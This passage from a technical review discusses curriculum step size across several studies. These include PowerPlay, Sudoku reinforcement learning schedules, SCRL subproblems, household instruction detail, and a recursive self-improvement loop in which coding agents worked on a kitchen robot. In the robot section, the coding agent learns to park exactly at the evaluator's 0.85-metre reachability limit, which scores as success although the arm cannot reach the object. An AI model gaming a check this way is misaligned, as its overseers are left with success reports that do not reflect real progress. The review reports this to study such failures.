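*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) also proves that going straight to the largest step can take exponentially many attempts. Its agent walks down a binary tree with H levels, turning left or right at each one. Every path has a cost, and only the leftmost path is within the budget. An agent that turns at random finds that path once in 2ᴴ attempts on average, so the expected number of attempts grows as 2ᴴ if it trains only on the full task.

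Their curriculum starts with a looser budget, which half of the agent's attempts satisfy. This teaches the agent the first turn. The budget then tightens in stages, and each stage teaches one more turn. The number of attempts needed grows only as H³. For 20 levels and a 5% failure probability, their formula gives about 12,400 attempts instead of about a million. However, it guarantees only that the agent turns left at least 90% of the time at each level, so the agent might still complete all 20 turns in only 14% of its attempts.

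The same idea helped a language model with 1.5 billion parameters answer arithmetic word problems in very few tokens (the word fragments such models produce). In an experiment on one laptop, the original model got 77% right but always exceeded the token limit. Training under the final limit from the start raised the share of correct answers within the limit to 61%, and tightening the limit gradually raised it to 74%. Direct training therefore underachieved but did not deadlock.

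### PowerPlay takes the cheapest step

Someone had to decide how those budgets would tighten. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a general method in which the learner invents its own next step, always looking for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve. Its basic version repeats four steps:

1. A search procedure generates a short candidate program and gives it a limited time to run.
2. The candidate invents a task and modifies a copy of the present solver.
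3. A check, also part of the candidate, has to establish that the present solver fails the new task, and that the modified solver can do both the new task and every task in the collection.
4. If the check succeeds, the modified solver replaces the old one and the task joins the collection. Otherwise the search discards the changes and tries another candidate.

"Simplest" here means quickest to find, counting the time to invent the task, solve it and confirm that no old skill has disappeared. In one version, the search gives shorter programs more time and doubles the overall limit whenever it runs out of candidates. If each extra bit halves a program's share and the limit is 1,024 computing steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets four.

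Rechecking every old skill would make each new skill take more computation to add than the last. Schmidhuber therefore suggests recording which parts of the solver each skill uses. If a change affects parts that three of 60 skills depend on, the system rechecks only those three. This favours small, local changes because they are quick to check.

In the invented example, PowerPlay would learn one choice at a time. A stage of one choice takes 102 attempts and a stage of five takes 132, so the search finds the smaller one first. It minimises the attempts needed for the next stage rather than the attempts per choice learned, and so takes 2,040 attempts in total, when stages of five would take 528. Schmidhuber lists this greedy search as a drawback, since many easy tasks can delay hard ones, at least for a while. He expects a solver that generalises well to run out of easy tasks soon, because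 learning a few of them makes many others solvable.

### Why it can continue without getting anywhere

PowerPlay accepts a task only together with a solver that can do it, so it never collects impossible problems. It also need not halt, because if the solver can grow and the supply of possible tasks is infinite, there can always be another task it cannot yet solve. Schmidhuber compares this to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any sufficiently powerful, consistent set of axioms leaves some true statement unprovable. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the stronger system will have an unprovable true statement of its own. When new problems are hard to find, a new task can also be to solve an old problem with less time or memory.

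Under the strict rule against forgetting, a solver of fixed size must eventually stop learning new tasks. It has a finite number of settings, and it can never return to an earlier one, because each earlier solver fails a task that all later solvers can do. Well before that point, the search may take so long that the learner is effectively in deadlock. Schmidhuber expects new tasks to become harder to find as the collection grows.

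The more immediate risk is that the solver collects trivial skills. If it memorises 5 + 1 = 6 without learning a rule for adding 1, then 6 + 1 and 7 + 1 each count as new tasks. PowerPlay would reject both if the solver had learned the rule, because it could already solve them. A solver that generalises badly can therefore collect more skills than one that generalises well, so the number of skills is a poor measure of progress.

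The system could give each trivial task its own unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber expects this to end when storage runs out, which would force the solver to use the same code for several tasks. He expects reuse to begin earlier in many systems, because a solution that reuses existing code is often quicker to find. The algorithm enforces the rule against forgetting, but it does not guarantee that the solver will reuse code.

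One of PowerPlay's two kinds of task, compressing old solutions, tends to improve generalisation, on the principle that a simpler rule that fits the same cases is more likely to fit new ones. In the other, the system searches for novelty by looking for cases where the present solver fails to generalise. Each such case tests how far the solver's abilities extend, but it need not resemble anything people want solved. Schmidhuber acknowledges that self-invented tasks can slow down learning on outside tasks, and suggests regularly inserting outside tasks to steer the system.

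### What the first PowerPlay experiments found

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, began with a small neural network that labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. Each new task was to change the network's label for one point while keeping its labels for all points from earlier tasks. About half of the search time went to simplifying the network by shrinking its weights.

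At first the network separated the two labels with a nearly straight line. After a few tasks the boundary began to bend, and it became more complicated as the collection grew. The tasks became harder, as intended. But each new label was just the opposite of the network's current answer, so the points had no correct labels, and the experiment could not show whether the network was learning anything useful.

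The other experiment used a network with 80 internal neurons that moved a small window over a photograph of Lugano. The view through the window was sharp at the centre and blurred at the edges. For each new task, the network received a random code and moved the window, or kept it still, until the network halted itself. Its internal state at that point became the goal for that code, and the network had to reach the same state whenever it received the code again.

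In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 67 different sequences of movements. It kept its old skills, as the algorithm requires, and often reused parts of them in new ones. Srivastava and colleagues showed that the method can keep accumulating skills. However, the goals were arbitrary, like the labels, so the 67 skills may be less useful than a single skill that somebody needs.

### Sudoku puzzles grouped too coarsely

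PowerPlay errs towards steps that are too small. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *AdaC-GRPO* what happens when steps are too large. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to solve 4×4, 6×6 and 9×9 Sudoku puzzles from pictures. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, an answer earned credit only if every cell was right.

A conventional Sudoku-solving program estimated how much deduction each puzzle required. The researchers used these estimates to split each grid size into four tiers, which made twelve groups. During training, a scheduler regularly tests the model on every group and follows three rules:

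- It considers only groups where the model's accuracy is between 30% and 80%.
- Among those, it picks the group with the highest accuracy, so the model comes close to mastering one group before it starts the next.
- If no group is in the range, the model goes back to the group it last practised, unless it already exceeds 80% on all of them.

In another version, the groups depended only on grid size, so there were three instead of twelve. Accuracy on the 9×9 puzzles fell from 0.219 to 0.012, or from 56 puzzles out of 256 to three. The table compares both versions with training that had no schedule. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that replaces groups with identical results:

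| Training | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Warm-up on worked solutions only | 49.3% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| GRPO, no schedule | 76.2% | 48.1% | 3.9% |
| DAPO, no schedule | 89.8% | 63.7% | 8.6% |
| Schedule with three groups | 64.8% | 55.5% | 1.2% |
| Schedule with twelve groups | 89.1% | 64.9% | 21.9% |

On 4×4 and 9×9 puzzles, the schedule with three groups did worse than no schedule at all. One reason is that an average over a large group hides the puzzles that would make good practice. At the end of training, the best model solved 48% of the easiest 9×9 tier and 2% of the hardest. Its average of 21.9% is below the scheduler's 30% minimum, so a scheduler that treated all 9×9 puzzles as one group would have ruled out the easiest tier along with the rest. (On the training puzzles, the average was already 31.5% when the model first reached this size, which is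 oddly higher than its final test score.)

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of skipping the smaller grids. When a model that had completed only the warm-up attempted 9×9 puzzles, all eight attempts failed in 99.7% of groups, so those groups provided no learning signal. Doubling the number of attempts reduced this share only to 99.4%. For a model that had first trained on the smaller grids, 54.7% of groups had no learning signal, with the share ranging from 22.7% in the easiest 9×9 tier to 86.8% in the hardest.

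The comparison between three and twelve groups may not show the effect of group size alone. The version with three groups solved 166, 142 and 3 puzzles at the three puzzle sizes, the same scores as CurrReFT, a rival method in the study that moves to harder puzzles on a fixed timetable regardless of the model's accuracy. If both sets of figures come from one run, the versions with three and twelve groups differed in their scheduling rule as well as their group size. The result for twelve groups is more reliable, since three runs solved 56, 53 and 54 of the 9×9 puzzles.

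The method also had outside help. The tiers came from the Sudoku program, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 300 worked solutions for the warm-up. But during training, the scheduler used only the model's own results. Even the full method solved only one of the 60 puzzles in the hardest tier.

### When to move on

The scheduler's limits act as mastery thresholds. The upper limit determines when the model has practised a group enough, and the lower limit determines when it is ready for a new one. Li and colleagues tried six combinations, each for a single pass through the training data. Converted from accuracies, these are the numbers of 9×9 puzzles solved, out of 256:

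| Lower limit | Upper limit 70% | Upper limit 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 17 |
| 20% | 29 | 31 |
| 30% | 36 | 36 |

The upper limit made almost no difference, but raising the lower limit from 10% to 30% doubled the number solved. If the model has mastered one group and solves 15% of the next, a lower limit of 10% lets it move on immediately, while a limit of 30% keeps it on the old group until that practice has raised its accuracy on the new one to 30%. A model can therefore benefit from more practice on problems it already solves well, although those problems give a weaker signal.

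The researchers did not try a lower limit above 30%, so the best value could be higher. If the limit were too high, however, accuracy on the new group might stop rising before reaching it, and the model would be in deadlock, practising the old group indefinitely.

Within the permitted range, choosing the group closest to mastery led to 31 solved 9×9 puzzles, compared with 18 for the group with the median accuracy and 11 for a random choice. These were also short runs, with only one for each selection rule.

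### Credit for part of a problem

Another way to reduce the step size is to keep the hard problem but give credit for partial solutions. Li and colleagues tried this in Sudoku by rewarding each correct cell, but accuracy on 9×9 puzzles fell to zero and overall accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 23.7%. They argue that the reward reinforced answers that looked right in places but broke the rules of the whole grid. A model can get many cells right by chance or easy deduction without making progress on the hard ones.

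Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had more success in mathematics with SCRL, a method described in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*. A separate language model turns the main steps of a worked solution into a series of smaller questions whose answers a program can check. The last question is the original problem. The learner sees all the questions at once and answers them in order in a single response.

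The method compares attempts separately on each question. Suppose a problem has three parts and the learner makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3, the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| B | Right | Right | Wrong |
| C | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | Right | Right | Wrong |

Ordinary GRPO scores only the original problem, which all four attempts failed, so it gives the learner no training signal. SCRL gives the text of part 1 an advantage of about +0.58 in attempts A, B and D and −1.73 in attempt C. For part 2, the advantage is +1 in B and D and −1 in A and C. Part 3 still provides no signal, but the learner can improve on the steps that lead to it.

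SCRL counts an answer only if all the earlier ones are right. If attempt C had got part 2 right after failing part 1, SCRL would still have marked part 2 wrong. This credit is harder to earn by luck than credit for single Sudoku cells, which may explain why partial credit helped in SCRL but hurt in Sudoku. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

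Half of the attempts use the original problem alone, because the learner will not have the smaller questions in tests. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, SCRL scored 4.1 points higher than GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one. On the three hardest benchmarks, the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt was 3.7 points higher than with GRPO, and its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts was 4.6 points higher, so the gains included problems it could not already solve reliably.

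The size of the parts still matters. Jiang and colleagues prove that the smaller questions can restore the learning signal, but the proof assumes that the learner sometimes gets each question right and sometimes gets it wrong. A first question as hard as the whole problem would give no signal either. The method also needs a worked solution and another model to divide it, so it doesn't suit a learner that must solve an unsolved problem on its own. However, Jiang and colleagues report that the gains don't depend on a strong model or carefully edited questions.

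### Coarse and fine instructions

So far, this section has covered how step size affects learning. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question about generalisation, using simulated household tasks. Its agents see a simple grid-based room, receive an instruction in words, and learn by imitating a planning program's solutions. The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as cleaning shoes or making tea, each described at several levels of detail.

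The study measures detail by width, the largest number of facts an agent has to keep track of at once to carry out an instruction. An instruction that takes at most one action has a width of 0. Walking to a rag has a width of 1, because only the distance to the rag matters. Carrying the rag to the sink has a width of 2, because the agent must also keep hold of the rag. Soaking the rag has a width of 3, and cleaning a second shoe without undoing the first has a width of 4.

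Width was a better guide to difficulty than the number of words, objects or verbs in the instruction. Agents succeeded less often as width increased, whether a task needed few instructions or many, while the other measures gave inconsistent results.

The researchers then trained separate agents on fine, medium and coarse instructions. When they tested each agent at the level of detail it had trained on, performance was high with fine instructions, fell with medium ones and recovered with coarse ones. This pattern held for three ways of producing actions.

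They also tested the agents on instructions of every width. The table includes agents that trained on mixtures, where "mostly" means three parts of one level to one part of each of the others:

| Training instructions | Width 0 | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 34.9% | 16.9% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Medium only | 12.2% | 22.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Coarse only | 26.3% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 22.9% |
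| Equal mixture | 42.7% | 38.4% | 40.8% | 28.6% |
| Mostly fine | 50.2% | 53.3% | 48.8% | 34.3% |
| Mostly coarse | 55.7% | 52.2% | 50.8% | 37.1% |

Agents trained on coarse instructions succeeded 26.3% of the time on fine ones, at width 0, while agents trained on fine instructions succeeded 1.0% of the time at width 3. The coarse-trained agents may have transferred well because they paid little attention to the instructions, so the apparent advantage of coarse training is uncertain.

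A coarse instruction is easier to guess from the picture than a fine one, so the agent has less reason to read it. If an agent is near some dirty shoes, the fine instruction could be to fetch the rag, soak it or wipe a shoe, but the coarse instruction is to clean a shoe in all three cases. A separate model trained to predict instructions from images had an average error of 0.078 for fine instructions, 0.063 for medium ones and 0.047 for coarse ones.

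Removing the instructions lowered the success rate by 36.3 percentage points for agents trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 for those trained on coarse ones. When the coarse-trained agents received only a description of the overall goal, they succeeded 15.6% of the time, barely more than the 12.8% with no words. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* attributes the recovery at the coarse end to the agents' reliance on vision. On this account, medium instructions are worst because they are harder to follow than fine ones and harder to guess than coarse ones.

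Every mixture of detail levels did better than any single level at every width. Agents trained mostly on coarse instructions scored highest at three of the four widths. The researchers still recommend mostly fine instructions, because agents trained that way performed nearly as well and relied more on what the instructions said.

Changing the detail of an instruction does not change the size of the problem. The agent has to clean the same shoes however someone describes the job, and the examples it imitates contain the same actions. The U-shape therefore does not show that medium-sized problems are bad practice. The transfer results also measure how well the agent follows instructions of a different kind, and a learner that chooses its own problems may not receive instructions at all.

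### Does the order matter?

In other experiments from 2026, the order of training examples made a negligible difference to compositional generalisation, the ability to solve new combinations of familiar parts. This seems to conflict with the Sudoku results, where a learner that moved gradually from easy to hard puzzles solved many more of the hard ones.

The two findings are compatible if order matters mainly when the learner would otherwise fail almost every time. Li and colleagues' tests of their schedule on other tasks provide some support for this. On a set of Chinese mathematics problems with pictures, the model solved 46.9% before training. GRPO raised this to 47.7%, and adding the schedule raised it to 48.7%. On 9×9 Sudoku, where the untrained model solved no puzzles, the schedule added 18 points.

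The invented example with 20 choices behaves in a similar way. It assumed that the learner guesses each choice with a 50% chance of being right. The table shows how the cheapest stage changes for a better learner, with the fixed cost still at 100 and stages that divide 20 evenly:

| Chance of getting each choice right | Cheapest stage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 choices | 528 |
| 70% | 10 choices | 271 |
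| 90% | All 20 choices | 108 |

At 90%, the learner gets the whole task right about once in eight attempts, so dividing the task only adds overhead. A curriculum that helps a weak learner can therefore slow a strong one. The right step size also changes as the learner improves, which is a reason to base it on recent results instead of a fixed schedule.

The size of the problems is also a separate choice from their order. Including small problems may be enough, even if they are shuffled among large ones. In Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph experiment, for example, the easier graphs helped but did not have to come first. In the household tasks, mixing instructions with different levels of detail likewise worked better than using any single level. But mixing does not always work as well as a schedule. When Tzannetos and colleagues drew the budget at random for each attempt, their agents did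 worse than with a budget that tightened as they improved.

The U-shape in the household tasks need not contradict the cost formula, where the middle sizes are best. The formula gives the number of attempts needed to learn one task, while the household study measures how often trained agents succeed with different descriptions.

There is less evidence on whether well-sized steps improve generalisation to new kinds of problem. Li and colleagues tested their Sudoku-trained model on five other benchmarks without further training. Its accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 3.4% to 6.2% and its crossword score from 0.051 to 0.075, but its accuracy on one video test fell from 69.5% to 68.4%. They compared the model only with a baseline model, not with the version that used three groups, so these small changes can't show whether finer steps helped.

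## A robot that rewrote its own skills for 123 rounds

The learner in the example with 20 choices could practise each block separately. A robot doing a household chore usually has to complete the early steps before it can attempt the later ones, so it may get the least practice at the steps it most needs to learn. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment at the National University of Singapore in which this happened. Coding agents (language models that write and run software) worked to improve a simulated robot's skills for 123 rounds over several weeks, but the robot never completed its target task.

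### How the loop worked

The robot was an arm on a wheeled base in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. It had to take mustard and mayonnaise from the counter and put them on the top shelf of the fridge, after moving anything already there to another shelf. The task takes about fifteen steps, and the condiments start out of view.

A Python program ran the task by calling skills, such as finding an object, approaching it and grasping it. The skills were also code, and they could call outside models, for instance to outline objects in an image. A round had five steps:

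1. The robot attempts each task, usually in four scenes. An evaluator with access to the simulator's true state judges every step.
2. The system groups the failures and selects a few problems to work on.
3. For each problem, a coding agent studies the records and camera images. It then rewrites a skill or requests a new outside model, which another agent finds, installs and tests.
4. New code has to fix the recorded failure in a replay. It then competes with the old code in fresh scenes and on a task the agent never sees.
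5. Code that passes goes live in the next round.

People chose the tasks, and the loop chose which failures to work on. People could also repair the harness (the evaluator, the tests, the system's memory and its description of the robot's hardware), but they were not allowed to write skills.

### From a new search skill to a standstill

The best result came in the first phase, rounds 1 to 36. At first, the evaluator reported only that the robot had pointed at the wrong thing, so the agent tried to choose better among the similar objects in view. When people corrected the evaluator to report that no camera could see the target, the agent responded by requesting a model that picks new viewpoints. It found that a bug in the planner marked the robot's own starting position as occupied. It requested a repair and wrote a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot was searching for objects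 it could not see.

In rounds 37 to 102, most of the new failures were in reaching and grasping, and they exposed errors in the harness. The evaluator counted anything within 0.85 metres of the arm's base as reachable. The agent learned to park right at that limit, with 276 recorded successes between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, but the arm could not reach the object from there. The hardware description also left out the torso lift, which would have brought the top shelf within reach.

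This phase introduced two easier tasks, moving an item to a cabinet and moving one to the sink. The sink task produced the first successes in round 78. Most were accidents in which the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object fell into the sink.

In the final phase, rounds 103 to 123, the agents installed many new models, but the outcome on the fridge task stayed the same. In three of the task's four scenes, the robot failed every time at finding the top shelf, and in the fourth it failed at grasping.

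Over the whole run, the agents made 847 proposals. Fifty-seven changes passed the tests, 51 of them changes to perception. The robot completed the fridge task in none of 486 attempts, the cabinet task in none of 256 and the sink task in 14 of 230. In nine of those 14, it had failed an intermediate step.

The final phase was close to deadlock. The loop kept returning to the same four problems (finding objects, finding regions, reaching, and grasping), and only two skill changes passed the tests in 21 rounds.

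### Why the work piled up on the first step

Let pⱼ be the probability that step j succeeds once the robot has reached it. The probability S of completing a task with m steps is the product of them all:

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Suppose a change raises pⱼ by Δ and leaves the other steps alone. The probability of completing the task then rises by

ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

The first bracket is the chance of reaching step j, and the last is the chance of finishing the task after it.

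For a task with fifteen steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the task's success rate S is 0.7¹⁵, or 0.47%. Raising step 5 from 70% to 90% increases S to only 0.61%, because the robot reaches that step in 24.0% of runs (0.7⁴) and completes the ten steps after it in 2.8% of the runs that pass step 5 (0.7¹⁰). The gain is therefore 0.240 × 0.20 × 0.028, or about 0.14 percentage points.

Raising any other step by 20 points would add the same amount, because the other fourteen steps multiply to the same number in any order. What differs between the steps is the evidence:

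| Step | Runs that reach it | Failures seen in 1,000 runs | Gain in task success from raising it by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 300 | 0.14 points |
| 5 | 24% | 72 | 0.14 points |
| 10 | 4.0% | 12 | 0.14 points |
| 15 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.14 points |

A loop that works on observed failures will therefore spend most of its effort at the start of the task. Wang calls this frontier lock, and argues that unreliable early steps reduce both the value of a later fix and the evidence for it. The example supports the claim about evidence better than the claim about value, since later steps reduce the value of a fix to step 1 just as much. The formula can also be written as ΔS = S × Δ/pⱼ, so a given improvement raises S most at the least reliable step, wherever that step comes in the task.

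Having little evidence also makes fixes to later steps hard to test. By a standard sample-size calculation, detecting a rise in one step's success rate from 70% to 90% takes about 60 trials each of the old and new versions. If every trial starts from the beginning of the task, it takes about 250 runs of each version for step 5 and nearly 9,000 for step 15. Detecting the improvement from task success alone would take about 46,000 runs of each version, while the whole experiment had 972 completed runs.

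The real robot was much less reliable than the one in the example. From round 66 on, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step and only 0.9% got through five. That is equivalent to a success rate of about 39% per step. If the remaining ten steps were no better, the robot would complete the task about once in 1.4 million attempts. A new grasp skill in round 118 beat the old one in repeated tests on unseen scenes, including one from the held-out task, but none of the next 60 attempts at the three tasks succeeded.

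A step can also fail because of a mistake in an earlier one. If the robot parks in the wrong place, the failure may not show until the arm tries to move two steps later, and the loop then sends the agent to repair the wrong skill.

Santucci and colleagues' robot neglected the last sphere in the chain because it had no incentive to light the ones before it. The kitchen robot, by contrast, started at the beginning every time but rarely got far enough to practise the later steps.

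### The same evidence and a faulty memory

The simulator was deterministic, each task reused four scenes, and the system kept its best task programs unchanged. From round 90 to round 102, every fridge and cabinet scene had the same outcome each time. The loop kept giving the agent problems it had already seen more than twenty times, along with hundreds of thousands of tokens of its own history. The 486 fridge attempts therefore contain far less information than 486 independent trials.

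The history also contained mistakes. The agent could save a request for a new model in either of two places, but for much of the run the system treated requests in one of them as code. It tested them, found that they did not change the robot's behavior, and recorded them as failed attempts. This happened to 88 proposals, 46 of them about finding the right region of the fridge. The agent later declined 15 times to work on a problem because its history showed that it had already made the request, even though the system had never tried the idea.

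### Tests too coarse for a partial fix

To pass the replay test, a change had to fix at least 60% of the recorded cases of a problem. Most problems had only one or two cases, so a change that fixed one of two scored 50% and failed. 119 changes fixed at least one case but failed the tests. Some of these were probably useful first steps, though others may have fixed a case by luck.

The tests in fresh scenes could also be too lenient. If the old code already succeeded in all of them, the new code did not have to do better. Between rounds 40 and 65, 22 changes passed without a win or loss against the old code. The results were noisy too. When the system repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new code had differed, 16 of the differences did not recur. HeirCommit compared language models on 32 questions, and small improvements were hard to distinguish from luck there too, but the robot's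 tests usually had far fewer cases.

### Three thousand lines to find a shelf

On the fridge task, the robot's most common first failure was not finding the top shelf. It relied on two image models. SAM 3 outlines whatever matches a short phrase, so it can find shelves but can't single out the top one. Florence-2 accepts a longer description, but its outlines spread over several shelves.

The coding agent could not change what these models could recognize, so it wrote geometric rules about edges, recesses and neighbouring surfaces. The skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and it relied on another skill with 5,032 lines and 48 thresholds. The rules fitted particular views of the fridge rather than the meaning of "top". In 27 attempts at a problem with two recorded scenes, every attempt fixed the same scene and none fixed the other. One version passed every test in round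 36, but the problem returned when the task programs and camera viewpoints changed.

The robot lacked a vision-language model to work out which shelf the instruction meant. Wang gave four recorded views to Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and it correctly located both the top shelf and the one below in all four. Four views are too few to measure the model's reliability, and the robot would still have had grasping failures even if it had always identified the right shelf.

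The coding agent was a vision-language model and had pictures of the failures, but it could influence the robot only through code. It kept requesting repairs to the Florence-2 component, and the loop turned to vision-language models only after a person suggested them. The agents then installed several, but no skill ever called them. The robot used none of the 12 models first added to the system in round 107 or later.

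### Proposed remedies

Wang recommends twelve changes to the loop and describes an experiment that could refute each of eleven of them. The run tested none of the recommendations. The main ones match the causes above:

| Cause of the stall | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The robot rarely reaches later steps | Start test runs from states beyond the failing step |
| The loop blames the wrong step | Check whether each step could have succeeded from where it began |
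| Every round gives the same evidence | Keep a few fixed scenes to catch regressions, but spend part of each round on new ones |
| Memory records untried ideas as failures | Label each idea as rejected, untestable, pending or never run |
| Tests reject partial fixes and accept lucky ones | Set pass marks that suit the number of cases, and repeat any comparison that shows a difference |
| Code stands in for a missing capability | Let the agent switch to another kind of model when its rules keep multiplying |
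| The robot never uses new models | Count a model as an improvement only once a working skill calls it |

Wang also suggests letting the agents insert or reorder steps in a task and propose repairs to the harness.

Other robot studies already start practice partway through a task. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. Practice for each later skill began from saved states in which the previous one had succeeded. This took fewer training steps than learning the whole task at once, but the two methods also differed in their rewards and in how much of the movement the researchers had scripted, so the benefit of the saved states alone is unclear.

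*RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts repairs from the point of failure where feasible and keeps an update only if it raises task success. In eight rounds, the robot's learned controller improved from 11.0% to 84.1% on LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered versions of standard manipulation tasks. Unlike Wang's system, it also trains the controller on successful repairs, so starting from the point of failure is only one possible reason for the gain.

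Tests that start from saved states can also give misleading results. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) found that skills that work reliably in their training conditions can fail badly in a chain. They failed mainly because earlier skills had changed the surroundings, for instance by leaving a drawer open or moving another object. Tests that start partway through a task therefore need states that resemble what the earlier skills actually leave behind.

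There is better evidence for choosing carefully which steps to practise. In *AdaRSI* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent first improves how the robot calls its learned controller, then trains only the steps that still fail. On 16 unfamiliar multi-step kitchen tasks, average success rose from 4.6% to 13.3%. Training every manipulation step reached 11.1% and used about three times as much computing time. Results varied widely between tasks. Success at sorting bottles for recycling rose from 0% to 54%, while eleven of the 16 tasks ended at 6% or less.

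### What one run can support

Wang, the sole author, ran the experiment once, in one simulator and one kitchen layout, with no control group, and changed the coding agent's model or reasoning effort twice during the run. The records are good evidence that each fault occurred, but they can't show how much each one held the robot back, or whether fixing them all would have been enough.

The loop also depended on people, who made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every change the tests accepted. The coding agent was the first to diagnose several of the faults, often while explaining why it declined to change a skill, but only people could fix them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of similar systems, concludes that experiments on physical systems have not yet isolated any gain from a system improving its own method of improvement.

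### Robot systems that did succeed

Wang compares the experiment with three other systems in which coding agents did improve robots. *RHO* (2026) evolves whole folders of robot code and reached 70.0% on Robosuite, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO. The harnesses in the other two systems address some of the faults in Wang's.

In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) record the inputs, results and images for every call a program makes to the robot, so the agent can see which call went wrong. A fix enters the skill library only after a separate agent has reproduced its success. With Claude Opus 4.6, average success on LIBERO-PRO was 14% for a basic version, 62% with the detailed records and 72% when the agent also searched among several different programs. With Claude Opus 5.5, the full system reached 99%.

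ASPIRE also retries tasks that went badly early on, once its library is complete. In one test with Claude Opus 5, it retried five low-scoring tasks. Success rates rose from 0% to 52% and 72% on two tasks that involved putting something in a drawer, but stayed at 0% for putting a mug in a microwave. The retries included further debugging, so the larger library may not explain the whole gain. Still, a task with no successes early in training may become learnable later.

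In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, people first help the agents build reliable ways to reset the scene and check the result. These then stay fixed while the agents improve the robot's controller without human help. For delicate tasks, the reset puts the robot at the start of the hardest part, much as Wang recommends. Real robots reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie, although an attempt could include several retries.

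Wang sees the harness as the main difference. ASPIRE makes failures easier to diagnose, and ENPIRE treats resetting and checking as a separate part of the system. The tasks also differ, as the fridge task combines a long chain of steps with an instruction that depends on how the shelves relate to one another.

ASPIRE's results partly support this view. GPT-6 Astra, which Wang used from round 76 on, scored at least 96% on three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks with ASPIRE's harness, so the same model can do well on shorter tasks in another system. But the model also matters. On one of these groups, with the same harness and an empty skill library, success ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5. A stronger model might have made more progress on the fridge task than Wang's explanation suggests.
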